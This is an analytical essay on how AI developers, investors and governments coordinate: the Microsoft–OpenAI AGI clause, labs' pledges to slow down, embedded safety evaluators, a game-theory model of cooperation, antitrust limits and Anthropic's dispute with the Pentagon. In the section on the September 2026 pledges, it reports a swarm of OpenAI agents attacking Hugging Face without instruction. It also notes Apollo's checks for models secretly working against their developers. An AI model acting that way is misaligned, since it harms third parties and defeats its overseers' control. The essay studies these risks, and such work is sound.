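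In the September 2026 survey *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems while they are in use, not including flexHEGs. Fifteen of the twenty use technology that companies already run commercially, but Ansari judges none of them adequate when the party operating the AI has the capabilities of a major state and wants to cheat. The tools work best when the operator cooperates, which rival governments sharing control could not count on.

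Ansari also notes that developers now get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, so the size of the original training run is a poorer guide to what a system can do. Chip rules that limited only training would miss these gains. The approvers could update the rules, which is the main attraction of having them expire every few months, but if every state had to agree, a single state that benefited from the gap could block the update.

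## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Chips controlled by several states are still only a design, but Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have already shared AI technology under a contract that said who would yield. From 2019, Microsoft could use what OpenAI had built until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that does most jobs better than people. Microsoft would then have to give up its claim to later technology. OpenAI never invoked this rule, which the companies rewrote in October 2025 and dropped in April 2026.

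### What each company brought and feared

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, but it needed more computing power than donations could buy. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019), in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI*, said OpenAI would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" in return. Limiting the licence to pre-AGI technologies let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising it AGI, the technology OpenAI most wanted to keep for everyone's benefit.

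Microsoft feared becoming dependent on OpenAI. In an email of April 2022, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its early personal computers. The email came out in May 2026, when Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to GeekWire, he said that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

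The contract made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and limited the size of the models it could train. Microsoft would have had no comparable system of its own if OpenAI had cut it off.

### A verdict by OpenAI's board

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter has nearly the same wording, and also contains a promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that its six-member nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that its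 licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology.

OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, and its board decided when to make one. The definition of AGI did little to restrain the board, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most tasks or most wages. A system that did nearly all office work but no physical work might meet the definition by one of these measures and not by another. Microsoft could have sued, but a court would have had to settle a question that computer scientists disagree on, and Microsoft might have lost access while it waited for a ruling.

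OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI, since Microsoft supplied its money and computers, and a declaration that looked dishonest would have put both at risk. But that restraint weakened as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers, so a declaration could become more likely without any change in the technology. If Microsoft thought there was a 10% chance of a declaration each year, it would estimate only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of still having access after five years, which is a poor basis for planning products such as its Copilot assistants.

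The two chief executives held opposite views of how close AGI was. Futurism, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in 2025 that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought his company was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Nadella had already dismissed such claims in a podcast as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder. Each man's opinion matched his company's interest in the contract. Both opinions may have been sincere, but neither company could safely rely on the other's.

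### A test based on profit

The companies seem to have tried to make the trigger more concrete. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the technology news site The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The maximum came from OpenAI's 2019 cap on investors' returns, which was 100 times the investment for the first round, with any excess going to the nonprofit.

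The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit target as an addition to the earlier definition. The target protected Microsoft well, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It also made the clause more about repaying investors than about judging machine intelligence, because Microsoft would lose the technology only once OpenAI could pay the early investors everything it owed them.

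Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but the reported test depended on the *ability* to generate them, which is a forecast. OpenAI could have argued that a new system would earn $100 billion within a few years, and Microsoft could have pointed to OpenAI's current losses. The test also measured the wrong thing if the aim was to keep very powerful technology out of commercial hands. A system that could do most human work would not have met it if competition had driven the system's price down to the cost of running it.

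### Verification by a panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, a change that would make it easier to sell shares to the public. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval to get the AGI clause removed. OpenAI was rumoured to be considering legal action over anti-competitive behaviour.

Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others, and it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from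 Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued and also gained a large shareholding.

OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone, and neither could the panel, which would only review a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI made no declaration, the clause would have no effect, however capable OpenAI's systems became. OpenAI still had good reasons to declare, since verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft had one reason to welcome a declaration, because until then any model it built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology had to stay below a limit on computing power. Apart from that, Microsoft would want the panel to reject the declaration.

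Pressure would therefore have shifted from the board to the choice of experts, the evidence they saw and the standard they applied. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the companies had not made clear how the panel would work or which definition it would use, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* asked who would choose its members. The profit test would have been hard to apply by then, because its $100 billion figure came from caps on Microsoft's returns that the restructuring removed. In February 2026 the companies said only that the definition and process were unchanged. Like the users of any shared signal, Microsoft and OpenAI needed to agree on the odds of each outcome, which would have been difficult without knowing who would sit on the panel.

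The more useful change made the panel's verdict matter less. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. A wrong verdict could still have cost Microsoft a lot of money, but could no longer have left its products without a model. With less at stake, the loser should have found the decision easier to accept.

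### Dates instead of a verdict

The October terms lasted six months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the renegotiation began because OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach its contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes themselves. OpenAI (2026) published the new terms on 27 April 2026 in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft posted them too. Revenue share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

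| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides that AGI has arrived** | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then a panel | Nobody |
| **Microsoft's rights to models** | Until AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| **Exclusive rights** | Until AGI | Until AGI | None |
| **Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue** | Only from technology before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, capped |

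*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The person mentioned access to a frontier model, a guaranteed revenue share and relief from the fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. But in October Microsoft had already secured the models through 2032, whatever the panel decided, so the new certainty was mostly about money.

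In return for that certainty, Microsoft accepted a cap on OpenAI's payments. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue. (One of the Financial Times's sources thought the cap was probably annual, but both companies call it a "total cap".) Suppose Microsoft expected an uncapped share to bring in $60 billion by 2030 unless the panel verified AGI at the start and ended the payments. A certain $38 billion would be worth more on average if Microsoft put the chance of that early verification above 37%. Microsoft also gained by no longer paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

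The cap preserves a little of what the old clause did. OpenAI would probably earn the most if it built something close to AGI, and the cap would then limit Microsoft's share. Unlike a decision by the board or the panel, the cap depends on sums that both companies can audit.

Press reports have confused two points about these terms. Both companies say Microsoft's licence runs "through 2032" and promise nothing later, so it should be taken to end with that year unless they extend it. The Financial Times report instead has Microsoft keeping a non-exclusive licence after 2032. The companies also almost certainly did not revise their partnership again in July 2026. Malik (2026) wrote late that month in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that they had, but the terms he lists are those of April, and he cites no new agreement. In late October, Infobae's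 *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) still described the April agreement as the one that governs OpenAI's payments.

### What a date cannot respond to

Neither company can change when 2032 arrives, and neither will need experts to confirm that it has. So a date is the kind of clear cue that Maynard Smith and Parker found to work well.

The companies can still time their actions around a date to gain an advantage. OpenAI could hold back a strong model until 2033, or sign contracts that bring in revenue after 2030. It could also use its best system only inside the company. In the October terms, Microsoft's research rights covered models meant for internal use, and those rights were due to expire sooner than its product rights. OpenAI told the Financial Times in April that it was winding down transfers of its most advanced research, except what Microsoft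 needed to sell products. The companies have not said whether they kept October's definition of research. If they did, Microsoft might never see a powerful system that OpenAI chose not to release.

A known end date also gives Microsoft several years to prepare. It began after October, when it set up a team to work on what it calls humanist superintelligence. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft had frontier models of its own and was free to compete with OpenAI directly. This makes the end of the licence less threatening to Microsoft, but it also gives OpenAI more reason to share as little as the contract allows.

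The main weakness of a fixed date is that it doesn't depend on what the system can do. If OpenAI releases a system in 2028 that can do most human work, Microsoft's licence will cover it like any other model, and the licence will end in 2032 even if progress stalls. Exame (2026) points out that there is no longer a panel to recognise AGI and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it.

This matters beyond the two companies because the 2019 clause gave a nonprofit board a way to withhold an unusually powerful technology from its largest commercial partner, and the April announcements contain no equivalent. But the loss is smaller than it seems, because the clause settled who could exploit AGI without requiring anyone to show that it was safe. It also would have worked only if the board had been willing to act against OpenAI's main supplier of computing power.

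### A better rule or a change in strength

The April terms can easily be seen as replacing a worse convention with a better one. A trigger that OpenAI could pull, or that a panel might misjudge, made it hard for Microsoft to plan and gave both companies a reason to argue about the meaning of "AGI", a term neither chief executive liked. Removing the trigger could help both companies, regardless of which was stronger.

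Bargaining power explains more of the rest. Microsoft got the panel and the longer rights when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. By spring 2026, OpenAI had other partners. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google. Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal but did not sue. In Foley's view, the new agreement seemed to formally approve what was already happening. Without Amazon's offer, it is hard to see why Microsoft would have given up its exclusive rights that spring.

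But Microsoft needed exclusivity less than before, because it had its own models and was working more with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Wes Miller, an analyst Foley quotes, thought neither Microsoft nor OpenAI was clearly in the lead any more.

Both readings are therefore partly right. The switch from a verdict on AGI to a date looks like an agreed improvement, but the exclusive rights that each version gave or took away depended heavily on each company's leverage over the other at the time. The history also provides little evidence about whether Microsoft would have obeyed the original rule, because Microsoft used its veto over the restructuring to weaken the clause before OpenAI tried to enforce it.

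The dates may not be final either. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April agreement as at least the third revision since the start of 2025, and the terms could change again before 2032 if the balance of power between the companies shifts. For now, both companies would lose a lot from a breach. Microsoft still owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, and its commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion that quarter, almost 11% of Microsoft's sales. OpenAI still relies on Microsoft as its primary cloud provider.

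## Rival laboratories and the promise to slow down

Either Microsoft or OpenAI could have gone to court over their contract. Competing AI developers have also said when they would give way or slow down, but mostly in public statements that a rival cannot enforce. These developers fear a race in which each company neglects safety because it expects the others to do the same.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

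In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Under OpenAI's charter, the developer that is behind yields to the one that is ahead. OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, though it cannot see the rival's unreleased models. The charter also doesn't cover a close race. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 70% chance, it could argue that Anthropic would not get there first.

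OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping the promise, while breaking it would do some damage to its reputation. The charter does not call for a matching promise from rivals, so they would have nothing to withdraw if OpenAI broke its own.

OpenAI has used the clause to reassure the public. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome.

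The status of the charter's clause is less clear. On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of their AGI clause, OpenAI published a new set of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found that they do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But the charter was still on its website on 24 June, with the clause intact. OpenAI seems to have neither withdrawn nor restated the promise, and a rival would be unwise to count on it.

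No laboratory is known to have invoked the clause in OpenAI's charter, though at least one commentator has. OpenAI has kept competing, but Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that it should yield to Anthropic because Anthropic fits the charter's description of a safety-focused competitor.

### A pause that only the leader owes

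In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to hold back any of its own models that it judged too dangerous until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A promise to slow down that applies only to a leader reverses the roles in OpenAI's charter, because the developer in front yields. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead and needs four months to fix a safety problem. It can stop, fix the problem and still be two months ahead. If its lead were only two months, it would restart two months behind, and a less careful company might then have the most advanced model. Limiting the promise to a leader therefore makes it easier to keep, and so easier to believe.

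Anthropic's promise to slow down has no effect in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic also has to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. If two laboratories followed the same rule and each judged itself to be behind, neither would stop.

If every laboratory adopted the rule, it could work as turn-taking. The leader would pause, a follower would catch up and pass it, and the new leader would then have to pause. If only one laboratory is bound by the rule, the others can use its pause to catch up.

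Anthropic can also change the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier case. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements (ASL-4) by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. By then its policy gave general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

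A company may have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote before it understood the technology. But if it can rewrite a promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice, rivals have little reason to rely on the promise and slow down.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. He gave two reasons. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which was speeding up progress. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could do catastrophic damage.

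He did not propose a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
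3. Democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the proposal but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

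Under the evaluator pledges, evaluators can report anything alarming they find, but no finding requires either company to slow down or stop training. The second step would need these pledges, because a company that agrees to a speed limit has to know whether its rivals are keeping to it.

Anthropic took a risk by going first, since OpenAI could have learned from the evaluators' reports without admitting any evaluators itself. Amodei explains why rivals follow as a "race to the top". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies take much more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. If he is right, a company that refuses to match a popular pledge loses staff. But he is describing his own strategy,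 and OpenAI had other reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked its evaluation programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments.

### What access the evaluators received

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

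OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The fullest published terms are for Apollo Research, which will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes those terms, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives more detail on METR's terms.

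| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve it before substantive talks with others |
| **Information withheld** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
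| **Publication** | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Researchers objected that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the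 relationships over time. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Anthropic came closer to its pledge, at least with METR. Its other evaluators get less, and those in its lowest tier need its approval to publish. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) concludes that the commitment has not "entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because even a well-meaning laboratory has intellectual property to protect. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

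Access has limited use without enough people to examine the material. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to a speed limit. Like the guarantee processors in the chip design, it could do this without revealing how either company trains its models. But Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and it keeps its METR team separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. The companies would have to agree on what METR could pass on.

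### The agreement to test each other's models

Rivals could examine each other instead of relying on outsiders. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a more formal version, which would have been legally binding. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* broke the news on 21 September, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data.

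Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said that the deal had reached the contract stage and then been "abandoned for unknown reasons", quoting a summary by The AI Daily Brief. The word "neared" in the original headline fits an uncompleted deal, but the evidence for the collapse is second-hand.

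Ehsan suggests several reasons why such a deal might fail. A tester could use the answers it collects to train a cheaper imitation of its rival's model. Its findings would also create a written record of known dangers, which could be expensive in court if the rival released the model anyway. Musk made the same point about liability. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that they ended the talks.

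The 2025 exercise shows that the two companies can cooperate on a limited project when both choose to. The main advantage of a binding contract over a voluntary exercise would have been to make it harder for either company to refuse the next round of tests after an embarrassing result, which may also have been a reason not to sign. Even under the contract, neither company would have had to delay a model that failed, and testing only released models would have missed the systems that worried Amodei most.

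### Young's steering wheel

The question is whether competing developers could keep an agreement that each might gain by breaking. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) compares them to passengers who crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. Young models their competition as a repeated game in which companies and states choose how much computing power to devote to AGI and whether to share what they learn. He claims that under certain conditions there is an equilibrium in which everyone always cooperates and shares.

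A developer benefits from its own technical capability, from the common pool of knowledge and from shared security. It loses when rivals become more capable. In the proof sketch, Young reduces all this to three payoffs:

- Cooperating brings μβ, where β is how fast sharing adds to common knowledge and μ is how much a developer values that knowledge.
- Defecting brings λα, where α is how fast a developer's own work improves its capability and λ is how much it values the improvement.
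- Punishment brings ξ, which Young describes as a loss of security.

He then applies the standard condition for lasting cooperation in repeated games.

Two of the theorem's conditions, β > γ + ξ/μ and ξ ≥ λα/δ, together imply that, from the start, a developer gets more by cooperating (μβ) than by defecting (λα). Here γ is how much sharing speeds up a developer's own progress, and δ is the weight it gives the next round. Multiplying the first condition by μ shows that μβ is larger than ξ, and the second makes ξ larger than λα because δ is less than 1. For example, if λα and μ are both 1, δ is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, then ξ must be at least 1.11 and β more than 1.21, so a developer gets more than 1.21 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

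The theorem therefore covers only cases in which nobody is tempted to cheat, which are not the cases that worry Amodei. The sign of ξ also seems to be wrong, because as written a punished developer would get more than a successful cheat.

Young's treatment of monitoring has another gap. He assumes that an audit catches a defecting developer 80% of the time, but his proof sketch relies on a theorem for games with perfect monitoring, in which every player can see what the others have done. This mismatch can matter a lot if a developer can ever gain by defecting, but otherwise it makes no difference.

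Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players get 3 a round for cooperating, 4 for cheating and 1 after cooperation ends, shows how much. Suppose that a developer discovers its rival's cheating only through an audit, which exposes it with probability q in each round. Cooperation then lasts if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

With perfect monitoring, q is 1 and δ must be at least 0.33. If the chance of detection is 80% every round, δ must be at least 0.38, so cooperation is only slightly harder to sustain. But Young's audits are random. If inspectors visit a given developer in one round out of ten, q falls to 0.08 and δ must be at least 0.86. The frequency of audits therefore matters much more than the 20% chance that an audit misses a violation, which is a good argument for evaluators who stay inside a company instead of visiting occasionally.

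False alarms could also end an agreement. If five honest developers each faced a 2% chance of a false accusation every round, an agreement that ended after a single accusation would have only a 36% chance of lasting ten rounds. Young proposes graduated penalties, from warnings to exclusion, with a way back for developers that return to compliance.

His other proposals are demanding for competitors. Developers would register large training runs in advance, and the core members of a consortium would share their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic will not routinely show its model architecture even to METR, so it seems very unlikely to give OpenAI the weights.

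### Antitrust law

Even developers that trusted each other might not be legally free to agree to slow down. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. A pact to delay more capable models could look like such an agreement, because customers would have to wait longer for better products.

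Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

Much safety cooperation between AI companies doesn't limit output. Companies can share test methods, report incidents and let in outside evaluators without agreeing on when to release anything, and courts normally weigh the benefits of such arrangements against any harm to competition. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan on antitrust grounds. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement. Publicly offering to slow down if a rival does the same is riskier,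 because regulators may treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

The suspicion behind the law is reasonable. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories could certify each other's models in a way that keeps out smaller competitors without making AI much safer.

Legislation would avoid most of these problems, since companies that obey the same legal limit don't need a pact with each other. It would also stop each company from deciding for itself whether the conditions for slowing down have been met. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He still thinks a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

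Such a law would need a government willing to pass and enforce it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

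## Anthropic and the US government: who decides how a model is used

Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down relied on the US government, with which Anthropic was already in court. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, neither side gave way, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's response. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted who could use Anthropic's most advanced models.

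### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

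By January 2026 the terms allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". This yielding convention divided decisions by subject, giving Anthropic the final say on those two uses and the department on everything else.

Only the contract enforced this rule. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model the department had installed. The department could therefore have broken the rule without Anthropic finding out, which would be much harder with chips that need keys from several states.

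The limits caused no recorded trouble at first. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which made it hard for his negotiators to grant an exception.

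The government argued that elected leaders, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how the country fights. It also argued that commanders need to know a system will work when they call on it. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that military missions depend on.

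According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders offered in December 2025 to let the department call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. The department's worry is understandable because, even with this concession, an officer facing an attack would have had to call the company and wait for its answer.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A supplier controls its own product, but it has no veto over the armed forces if they are free to switch. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. His objection would be much stronger if Claude were the only system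 that could do the job.

The two sides may not have disagreed about any operation the department was planning. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were arguing about who would decide in future cases, and each wanted a rule that it would interpret itself. In a secret programme, the department's own lawyers would usually decide what "lawful" means.

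### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and cut the company off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

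Before the ultimatum, failing to agree would have had ordinary commercial consequences, with Anthropic losing a customer and the department losing a supplier. The ultimatum made failing to agree much worse for Anthropic. It was attempted coercion, because Hegseth relied on the harm he could do to Anthropic rather than on a rule Anthropic had accepted.

Anthropic still refused. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and called the decision final. Both sides had now made public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon.

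The two sides kept talking in private. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It presumably accepted some form of the "any lawful use" term, given Hegseth's January order. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival replacing his company. OpenAI's deal also made it easier for the department to do without Claude. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

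A government that buys from many companies can have reason to punish one, even if doing so costs more than the contract is worth, because the others are watching. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

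| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can be a risk** | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who could disrupt or manipulate a system |
| **Emergency ruling** | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
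| **Main ruling** | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
| **Did the government punish speech?** | Yes | No |

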